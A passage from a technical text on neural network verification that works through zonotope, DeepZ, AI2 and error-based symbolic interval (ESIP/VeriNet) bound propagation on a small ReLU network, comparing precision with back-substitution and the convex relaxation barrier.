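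x_i = c_i + G_i1 ε_1 + … + G_ip ε_p, with every ε_j in [−1, 1]

For a whole layer this becomes x = c + Gε. The vector c holds the centres, and the generator matrix G has one row per neuron and one column per error term. The zonotope is the set of values that c + Gε takes as the error terms vary. It can represent an input box exactly, with c at the middle of the box and the half-widths on the diagonal of G. In the running network, this gives x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2.

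A layer with weights W and biases v maps the zonotope to

W(c + Gε) + v = (Wc + v) + (WG)ε

The result is another zonotope in the same error terms, and it contains exactly the images of the points in the old zonotope. Positive and negative weights need no separate treatment, because each neuron has one expression instead of a lower and an upper one.

Concretisation sets each error term to its worst end, so the bounds on neuron i are

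c_i ± (|G_i1| + … + |G_ip|)

Applying the same rule to a linear combination of rows bounds the same combination of neurons. Albarghouthi gives an example with two outputs, 2 + ε1 and 4 + ε1 + ε2. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, but the second output minus the first is 2 + ε2, which is at least 1, so the second is always larger. Back-substitution would need a pass that starts from this difference, whereas a finished zonotope pass already provides the two rows to subtract.

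### Crossing a ReLU

A stable neuron keeps its row or becomes zero. An unstable neuron needs a parallel relaxation, whose two lines enclose a band.

Suppose z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and choose a slope s between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − sz is −sz for negative z and (1 − s)z for positive z. It is therefore 0 at z = 0 and rises towards both ends of the interval, reaching −sl at z = l and (1 − s)u at z = u. This gives

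sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ sz + h, where h = max(−sl, (1 − s)u)

As s increases, −sl grows and (1 − s)u shrinks, so the height h is smallest where the two are equal:

s = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l)

For the interval [−1, 3], the best slope is 3/4, which gives a band of height 3/4. A slope of 1/2 doubles the height. Moving the slope outside [0, 1] only increases the height.

The output of the ReLU lies somewhere in this band, at most h/2 above or below its middle line. A new error term can express this position:

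ReLU(z) = sz + h/2 + (h/2) ε_new

For each unstable neuron, the pass therefore multiplies the neuron's old row by s, moves its centre up by h/2 and adds one column to G, so G grows as the pass goes deeper.

The two lines have to be parallel because the coefficient of ε_new is a constant, so the form covers an interval of the same height h at every z. In DeepPoly's relaxation with lower line 0, the gap between the lines grows from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. To describe that triangle, the coefficient of ε_new would have to grow with z. Because z is itself a sum of error terms, the form would then contain products of error terms, and the matrix formula for the next layer would no longer apply. A verifier using zonotopes can still choose the slope that the two lines share.

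### The pass on the running network

The values z1 and z2 both have bounds [−2, 2], so each ReLU in the first layer has slope 1/2 and height 1. Neuron a adds the error term ε3 and neuron b adds ε4. In the second layer, c has slope 3/4 and height 3/4 and adds ε5, while d has slope 1/2 and height 1 and adds ε6. Each row below lists the centre and coefficients of one affine form:

| Neuron | Centre | ε1 | ε2 | ε3 | ε4 | ε5 | ε6 | Bounds | True range |
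|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| z4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| c | 9/8 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 2] |
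| d | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | 5/8 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 | −1/2 | [−2.25, 3.5] | [0, 2] |

In the column for ε3, the error in a reaches y through c with coefficient 3/8 and through d with coefficient −1/4, which add up to 1/8. If the verifier instead subtracted the range of d from the range of c, it would get [−2.75, 4]. All neurons share the same error terms, so the method preserves a linear relation between two neurons through every later layer, and errors that reach the same neuron by different paths can cancel.

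These bounds are the same as those from Fast-Lin, the back-substitution method restricted to parallel lines, and the two methods agree in general. Fast-Lin works backward through the network, accumulating a coefficient for each relaxed neuron and multiplying it by the height of that neuron's band. The zonotope pass starts with half that height and multiplies it by the same weights and slopes as it moves forward. In exact arithmetic, the two methods therefore produce the same hidden bounds, and so the same relaxations, at every layer. Error-based symbolic intervals keep equivalent information in a different form.

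### A lower line below zero

The zonotope's lower bound on y, −2.25, is looser than the −2 from plain interval arithmetic. It occurs at x1 = −1, x2 = 1, where a = 0 and b = −1, although a ReLU cannot output a negative value. The affine form allows this negative value because the lower line of the band falls to −h at z = l. As with Neurify's parallel lines, z3 then appears able to go negative, so c needs its own relaxation.

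An obvious remedy is to use interval arithmetic to correct the bounds. Since a and b are never negative, z3 is at least 0, so a verifier can clip its bounds from [−1, 3] to [0, 3]. Neuron c is then stable and copies the form of z3 exactly, without the error term ε5. The output becomes

y = 1/2 + ε1 − ε2/2 + ε3/4 + 3ε4/4 − ε6/2

with bounds [−2.5, 3.5]. The tighter bound on z3 has made the bound on y looser. Clipping corrects the numeric bound but leaves the affine form alone, and the form of z3 still falls to −1. When c counts as unstable, the relaxation multiplies this form by 3/4, which reduces its half-width from 2 to 1.5. The new error term adds back only 0.375. Treating c as exactly linear avoids the new error but keeps all of the old ones at full size.

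Clipping still helps if the verifier keeps intervals alongside the affine forms. From z3 in [0, 3] and z4 in [−2, 2], interval arithmetic gives c in [0, 3] and d in [0, 2], so y is in [−2, 3]. This is tighter than the result of either method alone.

Changing the slopes can help too. With slope 0, the band around a ReLU is the rectangle of interval arithmetic, and the first layer becomes a = 1 + ε3 and b = 1 + ε4. Then z3 has bounds [0, 4], and c is stable without any clipping. If d keeps its usual slope of 1/2, the output is

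y = 3/2 + ε3/2 + 3ε4/2 − ε6/2

with bounds [−1, 4]. The upper bound is worse, because a and b no longer refer to the inputs and x2 can't cancel in z3. But the lower bound now matches DeepPoly's, and the interval as a whole is narrower, 5 wide instead of 5.75. Both passes are valid, and intersecting their results gives [−1, 3.5].

### AI2 and DeepZ

Albarghouthi traces the use of zonotopes in verification to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot developed a version for program analysis in 2009. In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied zonotopes to neural networks, using general-purpose operations from program analysis.

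AI2 handles a ReLU by splitting the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is at least 0 and a part where it is negative. It sets the neuron to 0 in the negative part, then joins the two parts by enclosing them in a new zonotope. The two parts are not usually zonotopes themselves, so the split can add points that the network never reaches. The join can also add such points.

In a small example from the paper, four input points pass through a layer with weight rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), followed by ReLUs. The first output is 0, 1 or 2 at these points, but the final zonotope includes values down to −1, so AI2 can't prove that this output is never negative. Although the second output's range, [1, 3], overlaps the first's, [−1, 2], AI2 can prove that the second is never smaller than the first, because the second minus the first is 2 + ε3 − ε2, which can't fall below 0.

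The gain over intervals was large on deep networks. Gehr and colleagues tested nine-layer classifiers with 200 neurons per layer, on 10 images and six perturbation sizes δ. Each property allowed any pixel with brightness of at least 1 − δ to become brighter, up to the maximum of 1:

| Network | Proved with intervals | Proved with zonotopes | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 9 × 200 | 11 | 43 | 60 |
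| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

On the digit network, intervals proved none of the properties for δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half of them at every δ up to 0.085. Letting AI2 keep up to 64 zonotopes at once, instead of joining the parts after every split, raised the digit result only from 43 to 45. These tests are easier than the usual ones in one respect, because only bright pixels can change. In the paper's example of a handwritten 8, the largest δ lets 84 of the 784 pixels change, so the input set has far fewer dimensions than a box in which every pixel can vary.

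DeepZ, from a group that included three people who had worked on AI2, replaced the split and join with the single formula derived above. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) proves that the slope u/(u − l) gives the band of smallest area among all affine forms that change only the neuron's own row. The area is h(u − l), where h is the band's height, so minimising the area also minimises the height. The step takes time proportional to the number of error terms in the row, and the verifier can treat each neuron separately.

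On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved the same share of properties as Fast-Lin, as the algebra predicts, and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 also used zonotopes but was slower than both and much less precise, so a purpose-built ReLU step matters a good deal. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the computed bounds remain valid.

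The largest network in the experiments had 88,500 hidden neurons. With every pixel free to change by 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties in an average of 133 seconds. A smaller convolutional network, with 34,688 hidden neurons, shows how quickly the proofs disappear as the input box grows:

| Perturbation | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
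| 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |

The time rises because a larger box makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an error term. Both networks were trained with DiffAI, which minimises a loss computed from bounds of this kind. The results therefore show that DeepZ can handle networks of this size, but they provide little evidence of its precision on normally trained networks.

### Smooth activations and branching networks

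Any activation that fits inside a band can use the same construction. For sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped, Singh and colleagues take the smaller of the slopes at the two ends of the interval:

s = min(f′(l), f′(u))

The lower line passes through the curve at l and the upper line through the curve at u, so the output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Unlike the ReLU band, this band never extends beyond values that the activation can take. But a smooth neuron is never exactly linear, so every neuron adds an error term unless its input is a single number. The running time therefore depends much less on the size of the input box than it does for ReLU.

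That slope gives the smallest area only among bands that keep the output range exact. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020), a framework for robust training, drops this condition and uses the slope of the chord between the two ends. For a convex or concave activation, one line is then the chord itself and the other is the tangent parallel to it. For a sigmoid on an interval such as [−2, 2], both lines are tangents. There, the band of Singh and colleagues is 0.34 high and the output range is [0.12, 0.88]. The chord's slope reduces the height to 0.08 but widens the range slightly to [0.08, 0.92]. The thinner band will usually be better in a deep network, because the height is the part of the error that later layers can't link back to the inputs. The wider range matters more if the next step uses only the numeric bounds.

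In a network with skip connections, two branches split and later add their results. Ayers and colleagues point out that a verifier can add the branches' generator matrices G only if their columns refer to the same error terms. Otherwise, it has to place the matrices side by side. Adding unrelated columns can cancel independent errors, which makes the bounds invalid. Keeping separate columns for a shared error term gives valid bounds but brings back the dependency problem. A simple safeguard, which matches Albarghouthi's description, is to give every error term a fixed column from the start and set its coefficient to 0 wherever it is absent.

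### Comparing two runs of a network

Shared error terms can also link two separate runs of a network, which is useful for verifying global robustness. This property concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a large region instead of the neighbourhood of one chosen input. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) require two inputs within a distance δ of each other to receive the same class whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. The asymmetric version of the property applies when at least one of the two predictions exceeds the threshold, and the symmetric version applies only when both do.

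Subtracting two ordinary zonotopes gives loose bounds here. Suppose two copies of the example network receive the same input, so their outputs are always equal. The terms ε1 and ε2 cancel in the difference, but each copy has its own versions of ε3 to ε6. The forms don't record that these errors are the same, so the bounds on the difference are [−3.25, 3.25] instead of 0.

A differential zonotope avoids this by carrying a third set of affine forms for the difference between the two runs. Across a linear layer, the difference Δ becomes WΔ, since the biases cancel. At a ReLU, the method directly bounds ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), which is 0 when Δ is 0. The technique comes from VeryDiff, a tool for checking whether two networks are equivalent.

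For global robustness the inputs differ, so the method also has to encode how far apart they can be. If both runs used the same error term for an input, the two inputs would be equal and the proof would miss every other pair. With independent error terms, they could lie at opposite ends of the region. Athavale and colleagues use one large shared term and two small separate ones. For an input in [0, 1] and δ = 0.1, the two values are

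x = 0.5 + 0.45 ε1 + 0.05 ε2

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45 ε1 + 0.05 ε3

Their difference is 0.05(ε2 − ε3), which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The paper proves that this encoding covers exactly the pairs that are both in the region and within δ of each other.

The verifier TwoSafe combines these forms with a linear-programming check and splits the error terms when the bounds are too loose. The earlier tool for this property handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. With δ = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in about 1.4 seconds at a threshold of 0.6. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, it took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 and reached its two-hour limit at 0.6. Depth may explain part of this difference, but the networks also differ in their input regions and training. The activity-recognition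 network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

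## Carrying out an error-based symbolic interval pass

Error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP) also needs only one pass from the inputs to the outputs. At each ReLU, it follows the lower line of the band, whereas a zonotope follows the middle. ESIP keeps one linear equation per neuron, written in terms of the inputs, and a matrix of the changes that would result if earlier neurons were on their upper lines instead.

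The method appeared in code before it was described in print. ReluVal and Neurify originally carried two functions per neuron, but later versions of both switched to ESIP. Henriksen and Lomuscio described the method in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), where they also presented their own verifier, VeriNet, and credited the later Neurify code. Henriksen's master's thesis of the same title (2019) gives a longer account, with a worked example and a proof that the bounds are valid.

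### The equation and the error matrix

For neuron k, the equation q_k(x) gives the value that would enter the neuron at input x if every earlier neuron were on its lower line. The entry E_kh of the error matrix is the most this value could change if the earlier neuron h were on its upper line instead, and it is negative if raising h's output lowers the value entering k.

The pass starts with q equal to the inputs and with no columns in E. Each hidden layer, with weights W and biases v, then takes five steps:

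1. Cross the affine layer by replacing q with Wq + v and E with WE.
2. Bound each neuron. The lower bound l_k is the minimum of q_k(x) over the input box plus all the negative entries in row k of E. The upper bound u_k is the maximum of q_k(x) plus all the positive entries.
3. Use these bounds to choose a lower line s_k z + m_k and an upper line for the activation.
4. Replace q_k with s_k q_k + m_k, and multiply row k of E by s_k.
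5. Add a column to E whose only non-zero entry is e_k, in row k. This new error is the largest gap between the two lines on [l_k, u_k].

The output layer needs only the first two steps. Step 4 adds the intercept m_k to the equation but not to the matrix, because the matrix holds differences between values, where constants cancel. For a ReLU with parallel lines, s is u/(u − l), m is 0 and e is −ul/(u − l). A stable ReLU has no gap between its lines, so VeriNet leaves out its column.

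To see why the bounds are valid, take an earlier neuron h. Its true output is never below its lower line and never more than e_h above it, so the output equals the lower line plus t_h e_h for some t_h between 0 and 1. Carrying this through the layers gives an exact equation for every later neuron:

z_k(x) = q_k(x) + Σ_h E_kh t_h(x)

Step 2 sets each t_h to 0 or 1, and each input to one end of its range, whichever gives the worse bound. The bounds are loose because this treats the inputs and the different t_h as independent, which they are not. But each t_h has the same value on every path from h to k, so no neuron can be on both of its lines at once.

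### The pass on the running network

Both neurons in the first layer have bounds [−2, 2], so their lower lines have slope 1/2 and their errors are 1. The rest of the pass uses the parallel relaxation too:

| Neuron | Equation q | Error from a | Error from b | Error from c | Error from d | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 2] |
| b | (x1 − x2)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 2] |
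| z3 | x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 3] |
| z4 | x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | [−2, 2] |
| c | 0.75·x1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | [−0.75, 3] |
| d | 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 2] |
| y | 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1 | [−2.25, 3.5] |

The equation for y ranges from −1.25 to 1.25. Adding the one negative error gives the lower bound, −2.25, and adding the three positive errors gives the upper bound, 3.5.

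The signs in the last row also give the line that each neuron is on at each bound. At the lower bound, d is on its upper line and the other three are on their lower lines. At the upper bound, these positions are reversed. The effects of a through c and d partly cancel, as in the zonotope pass, so moving a to its upper line changes y by only 0.25. (VeriNet uses the sizes of such entries to decide which neuron to split.)

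The published version of Neurify gave [−2.5, 3] on this network. ESIP's lower bound is tighter, but its upper bound is looser and its interval is slightly wider (5.75 against 5.5). Neurify has an advantage at c because it relaxes the lower and upper functions of z3 separately. The upper function, x1 + 2, is never negative, so Neurify passes it through the ReLU unchanged. ESIP has one equation for both bounds and must relax c over the whole interval [−1, 3]. Kern and colleagues note that neither ESIP nor back-substitution can use such separate relaxations.

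In an example from Henriksen's thesis, ESIP gives tighter lower and upper bounds than the two-function method. An input x in [−1, 1] passes through a ReLU, whose output r goes to two neurons, ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r). The network outputs their sum, which has true range [0, 1]. The two-function method gives [−1/4, 5/4], which is looser than plain intervals. ESIP gives [−1/6, 1], because the error from the first neuron reaches the output as 1/3 on one path and −1/6 on the other. Henriksen reports that ESIP's bounds are usually much better in practice, but the running network shows that this is not guaranteed.

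### Subtracting errors before summing them

A verifier could compare a wrong class i with the correct class t by subtracting the lower symbolic bound on y_t from the upper symbolic bound on y_i. This could put a neuron that affects both scores on its upper line for one and its lower line for the other, because each bound has already summed its own errors.

The later Neurify code avoids this by subtracting the two rows of E first. The upper bound on y_i − y_t is then the maximum over the box of

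q_i(x) − q_t(x) + Σ_h max(E_ih − E_th, 0)

For c − d in the running network, subtracting the rows first gives [−2.25, 3.5] instead of [−2.75, 4], as with the zonotope. Each bound tightens by 0.5, entirely because of neuron a, whose errors in c and d are 0.75 and 0.5. In general, a neuron whose two errors have the same sign tightens each bound by the smaller of their absolute values. If the errors have opposite signs, as b's do, subtracting first makes no difference. Appending the difference to the network as an extra linear row has the same effect as subtracting first, because step 1 then subtracts the rows of E.

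Lemma 1 in the VeriNet paper contains an error that would affect an implementation. As printed, it adds the negative entries of E_ih − E_th instead of the positive ones. This gives a lower bound on the score difference, but proving that the difference is always negative requires a negative upper bound. The error is almost certainly a misprint, because the inequality just before the lemma uses the positive errors of the wrong class and the negative errors of the correct class, and Henriksen's thesis gives the solver constraint in the same form. On the running network, the printed formula gives 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1, which never exceeds 0.25. It would therefore appear to prove that y stays below 0.5, although y reaches 2.

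### Why ESIP and the zonotope give the same bounds

The two methods describe the same uncertainty with different variables. In ESIP, the output of a relaxed neuron is its lower line plus an error between 0 and e. Any such error can be written as

e/2 + (e/2)ε, with ε in [−1, 1]

This is the form that the zonotope uses.

The same substitution converts a whole row. Each entry E_kh becomes a coefficient E_kh/2, and half the sum of the row moves into the centre. Concretising the zonotope adds |E_kh|/2 for the upper bound, so the total contribution of h is

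E_kh/2 + |E_kh|/2

The contribution to the upper bound is E_kh/2 + |E_kh|/2, which equals E_kh if the entry is positive and 0 if it is negative, the same amount that ESIP adds. The contribution to the lower bound is E_kh/2 − |E_kh|/2, which keeps only the negative entries.

The rest of the proof goes layer by layer. Both methods start from the same input box, so they compute the same bounds for the first layer. If their bounds agree at a given layer, they choose parallel relaxations with the same slopes and heights. Both then multiply the existing coefficients by those slopes and by the next weight matrix, so their bounds also agree at the next layer. In exact arithmetic, they therefore compute the same bounds for every layer.

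The row for y confirms this. Its errors sum to 1.25, and half of that is 5/8, the centre in the zonotope table. Halving each error gives 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and −1/2, the coefficients of ε3 to ε6. Henriksen calls the two methods almost equivalent and expects them to give exactly the same output bounds.

Some practical differences remain. ESIP's result is already a pair of linear functions of the inputs:

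0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1 ≤ y ≤ 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 2.25

VeriNet passes inequalities of this kind to a linear-programming solver, which then needs no variables for the hidden neurons. ESIP uses the input set only when it concretises q, so verifying a Euclidean ball instead of a box would change only the minimum and maximum in step 2. A zonotope analysis would first have to enclose the ball in a zonotope.

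### What happens to lines that are not parallel

ESIP can use any valid pair of lines, although Kern and colleagues describe it, like the zonotope, as restricted to parallel relaxations. Neither the five steps nor the proof of validity above requires the two lines to have the same slope. But step 5 replaces the varying gap between the lines with its largest value, so the pair becomes a parallel band with the slope of the lower line.

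For a ReLU on [−2, 2] with lower line 0 and upper line z/2 + 1, the gap between the lines grows from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, so the error is 2. ESIP then allows any output from 0 to 2 at every z, which is the same rectangle that interval arithmetic gives. With the parallel lower line z/2, the error is only 1.

For any lower line with a slope between 0 and 1, the largest gap to the chord equals the height of the zonotope band with that slope, so the two methods agree for these lines as well. Back-substitution can do better with the same pair, because it uses the actual upper line wherever a bound calls for one. On the running network, the bounds on y compare as follows:

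| Lower lines | ESIP | Back-substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the upper line at every neuron | [−2.25, 3.5] | [−2.25, 3.5] |
| 0 for a and b, parallel for d | [−1, 4] | [−1, 3.5] |
| 0 for a, b and d | [−2, 4] | [−1, 3] |

In the last row, ESIP gives the same result as plain intervals because every unstable neuron is relaxed to a rectangle. The second row shows that a non-parallel slope can still help by making c stable, as it did for the zonotope.

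The restriction therefore applies to the band that ESIP propagates, not to the lines it accepts. A later fork of VeriNet avoids the restriction by computing separate lower and upper symbolic bounds.

### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

VeriNet does use non-parallel lines for sigmoid and tanh. Henriksen and Lomuscio choose each line to minimise the area between it and the curve. The upper line for an S-shaped function f on [l, u] is the first valid one of these:

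1. The chord between the two ends of the curve. It is valid if its slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at u.
2. The tangent at the midpoint, (l + u)/2. It is valid if it is at or above the curve at l.
3. The tangent that passes through the left end of the curve, (l, f(l)).

The rule uses the midpoint because the area under a line on a fixed interval depends only on the line's height at the midpoint. The tangent at the midpoint is lower there than any other tangent to the concave part of the curve. The rules for the lower line mirror those for the upper line.

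The third tangent has no closed formula, so VeriNet approximates it. It draws a line from the left end to the point on the curve at u, then moves to the positive z where the curve has the same slope as this line, and repeats from there. Every tangent found this way is valid, so VeriNet can stop after any iteration, and Henriksen's implementation uses at most two. For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], the first iteration moves the tangent point from 2 to 1.07 and the second moves it to 0.92. The exact tangent point is about 0.917.

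On that interval, the exact upper and lower lines are parallel by symmetry, so ESIP loses no precision by using their largest gap. The band is about 0.055 high, compared with 0.08 for the zonotope that used the chord's slope.

On [0, 4], the lower line is the chord, with slope 0.121, and the upper line is the tangent at 2, with slope 0.105. The gap between them is 0.17 at z = 0 and 0.11 at z = 4, so ESIP records an error of 0.17. Using the tangent parallel to the chord as the upper line would reduce the error to 0.14 but slightly increase the area between the lines, from 0.559 to 0.565. ESIP depends on the largest gap, so minimising the area is the wrong aim for it.

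Henriksen acknowledges that parallel lines might work better here, but found VeriNet's lines much better than naïve choices. VeriNet also proved more properties of sigmoid and tanh networks than DeepPoly did, and Henriksen and Lomuscio think these lines are the most likely reason.

### Uncertain weights and biases

The pass described so far assumes that the network's weights are known exactly. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extends ESIP to networks in which each weight and bias can lie anywhere in an interval. Bounds that hold for all of these networks could help train a network under a safety constraint, or search for small changes that repair an unsafe one.

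In the extension, the error matrix becomes a matrix of intervals because step 1 multiplies it by uncertain weights. The equation also has to include the weights and biases as variables alongside the inputs. It contains products such as w·x after one layer and w′·w·x after two, so it becomes multilinear instead of linear, meaning that it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed.

Meyer leaves the formal proof of validity to future work, but the argument with t_h appears to carry over, because for any fixed choice of weights, the exact equation for z_k(x) still holds and the errors for that choice lie within the interval matrix.

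The multilinear equation grows exponentially with depth and quickly becomes too large to use. If every layer has n neurons, storing the equation after l layers takes a matrix with 1 + n + n² + … + n^(2l+1) columns. With three layers of 20 neurons, the matrix could take up to 215 gigabytes. Ordinary ESIP needs only one coefficient per input and a constant for each neuron's equation.

Meyer compared this version with a method based on mixed monotonicity, which bounds a function using limits on its derivatives. That method bounds every block of consecutive layers ending at the current layer, then intersects the results. The tests used ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer and random uncertainty intervals within [−1, 1] for the inputs, weights and biases. The figures are averages over ten runs:

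| Layers | Method | Output width | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixed monotonicity | 21.2 | 0.067 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| 1 | ESIP | 21.2 | 0.79 seconds | 0.22 MB |
| 2 | Mixed monotonicity | 201 | 0.25 seconds | 0.46 MB |
| 2 | ESIP | 263 | 368 seconds | 81 MB |
| 3 | Mixed monotonicity | 2,144 | 0.64 seconds | 0.90 MB |
| 3 | ESIP | – | – | over 16,000 MB |

ESIP ran out of memory at three layers. Its wider bounds at two layers may come partly from a new dependency problem, because it treats an uncertain weight as a variable in the equation but as an independent interval in the error matrix. Meyer notes that ESIP often outperforms mixed monotonicity when only the inputs are uncertain. These results are therefore a reason to avoid only the extension of ESIP to uncertain weights.

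## Choosing a method by precision

On the running network, the methods give these bounds on the output y:

| Method | Bounds on y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 4] | 6 |
| Forward symbolic intervals | [−2, 3] | 5 |
| Zonotope | [−2.25, 3.5] | 5.75 |
| ESIP | [−2.25, 3.5] | 5.75 |
| Back-substitution with adaptive slopes | [−1, 3] | 4 |
| True range | [0, 2] | 2 |

Adaptive slopes are those chosen by the minimum-area rule. As before, forward symbolic intervals and back-substitution both use slope 0 at ties.

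Back-substitution gives the narrowest interval, but the reason is not that it works backward. With the zonotope's parallel lines, z3 has bounds [−1, 3] and z4 has bounds [−2, 2], and a back-substitution pass gives

y ≤ 3z3/4 + 3/4 − z4/2 = a/4 + 5b/4 + 3/4 ≤ 3x1/4 − x2/2 + 9/4 ≤ 3.5

y ≥ 3z3/4 − z4/2 − 1 = a/4 + 5b/4 − 1 ≥ 3x1/4 − x2/2 − 1 ≥ −2.25

These are the zonotope's bounds. The whole improvement to [−1, 3] therefore comes from the adaptive slopes.

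### Equal slopes give equal bounds

The same holds for any ReLU network. For layer k, let S_k be the diagonal matrix of slopes and τ_k the vector of band heights, which are 0 for stable neurons. The layer's output is its lower line plus an error:

h_k = S_k s_k + e_k, with 0 ≤ e_k ≤ τ_k

Substituting this into every layer before the target layer t gives

s_t = M_0 x + m + M_1 e_1 + … + M_{t−1} e_{t−1}

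where M_k = W_t S_{t−1} W_{t−1} ⋯ S_{k+1} W_{k+1}

and m collects the biases. The upper bound sets each error to 0 or to its full height, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Layer k therefore contributes M_k⁺ τ_k, whichever method computes the bound.

A forward pass and back-substitution compute the same M_k, since matrix multiplication is associative, and differ only in the order in which they multiply the matrices. A forward pass starts with W_{k+1}, at the right-hand end of the product, and multiplies by a new matrix on the left at each layer. Back-substitution starts with W_t, at the left-hand end, and multiplies on the right.

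This assumes that both methods use the same slopes and heights, which depend on the hidden bounds. Those bounds agree at every layer, by the same induction used to prove that ESIP and the zonotope are equivalent. The equality holds in exact arithmetic, but it can fail if an implementation clips the hidden bounds in only one method.

The argument does not hold when a neuron's two lines have different slopes. Which slope to use then depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and only a backward pass merges the paths that determine this sign before the slope is chosen.

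Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) use the equality in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, where they define DeepZ as back-substitution with parallel lines and note that more efficient implementations produce the same outputs.

### A case where the zonotope is tighter

Adaptive slopes don't always win. Take a network with one input z in [−2, 2] and output

f(z) = ReLU(z) − 0.5·ReLU(z + 2)

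The second ReLU is stable because z + 2 is never negative, so the output equals ReLU(z) − z/2 − 1. It is 0 at both ends of the interval and −1 at z = 0, so its true range is [−1, 0].

| Method | Bounds on f(z) |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 2] |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 0 | [−2, 0] |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 1 | [−2, 0] |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 1/2 | [−1, 0] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 0] |

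For z in [−2, 2], the zonotope represents ReLU(z) as z/2 + 1/2 + ε/2. Subtracting z/2 + 1 cancels z and leaves −1/2 + ε/2, which has the true range, [−1, 0]. Back-substitution gives a lower bound of −2 whether the lower slope is 0 or 1. With slope 0, the lower bound is −z/2 − 1, which reaches −2 at z = 2. With slope 1, it is z/2 − 1, which reaches −2 at z = −2. Each lower line equals the ReLU on one side of zero, but the minimum occurs on the other side, where the line lies below the ReLU.

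This example is the worst case for adaptive slopes because slopes 0 and 1 tie. For an input interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the corresponding network is ReLU(z) − s·ReLU(z − l), where s = u/(u − l). The zonotope gives the exact lower bound, ul/(u − l), while adaptive slopes give −u or l, whichever is closer to zero. The adaptive bound is between one and two times as far from zero as the exact one, and twice as far only when u = −l. On [−1, 3], for example, the exact bound is −0.75 and the adaptive bound is −1.

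A verifier can run both methods and intersect the results, or it can optimise the slopes. In the example, back-substitution with lower slope α gives a lower bound of −1 − 2|α − 1/2|, so an optimiser such as α-CROWN should move α to 1/2. An optimiser that starts from parallel lines at every neuron starts at the zonotope's bound, so if it keeps the best bound it finds, the result can't be worse than the zonotope's.

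### The convex relaxation barrier

Relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can be, even with the best possible slopes. For an unstable ReLU with input bounds [l, u], the smallest convex set that contains its graph is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and z and above by the chord. Back-substitution uses the chord and one lower line in any given bound, and a zonotope uses a band that contains the whole triangle. A linear program can impose all three sides on every neuron at once. If it also computes every hidden bound this way, it gives the tightest bounds that relaxing neurons one at a time allows.

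Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. On the running network, the limit is [−1, 3], which DeepPoly already achieves. No choice of lines can give a tighter interval, because none can exclude the two points in the triangle relaxation that reach its ends. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the triangles allow a = b = 3/2 and d = 0, which gives y = 3. At x1 = x2 = 0, they allow a = b = 0 and d = 1, which gives y = −1.

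α-CROWN can beat a typical linear-programming verifier without passing the barrier, because such a verifier doesn't compute its hidden bounds in this way.

Salman and colleagues treat the earlier methods as quick approximate solutions to this one optimisation problem and group them by the lines they use:

- Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use two lines with equal slopes.
- CROWN and DeepPoly can choose a different slope for the lower line.
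- A method by Wong and Kolter works on the dual problem, in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound. With parallel lines it is the same as Fast-Lin, and with adaptive slopes it is the same as CROWN.

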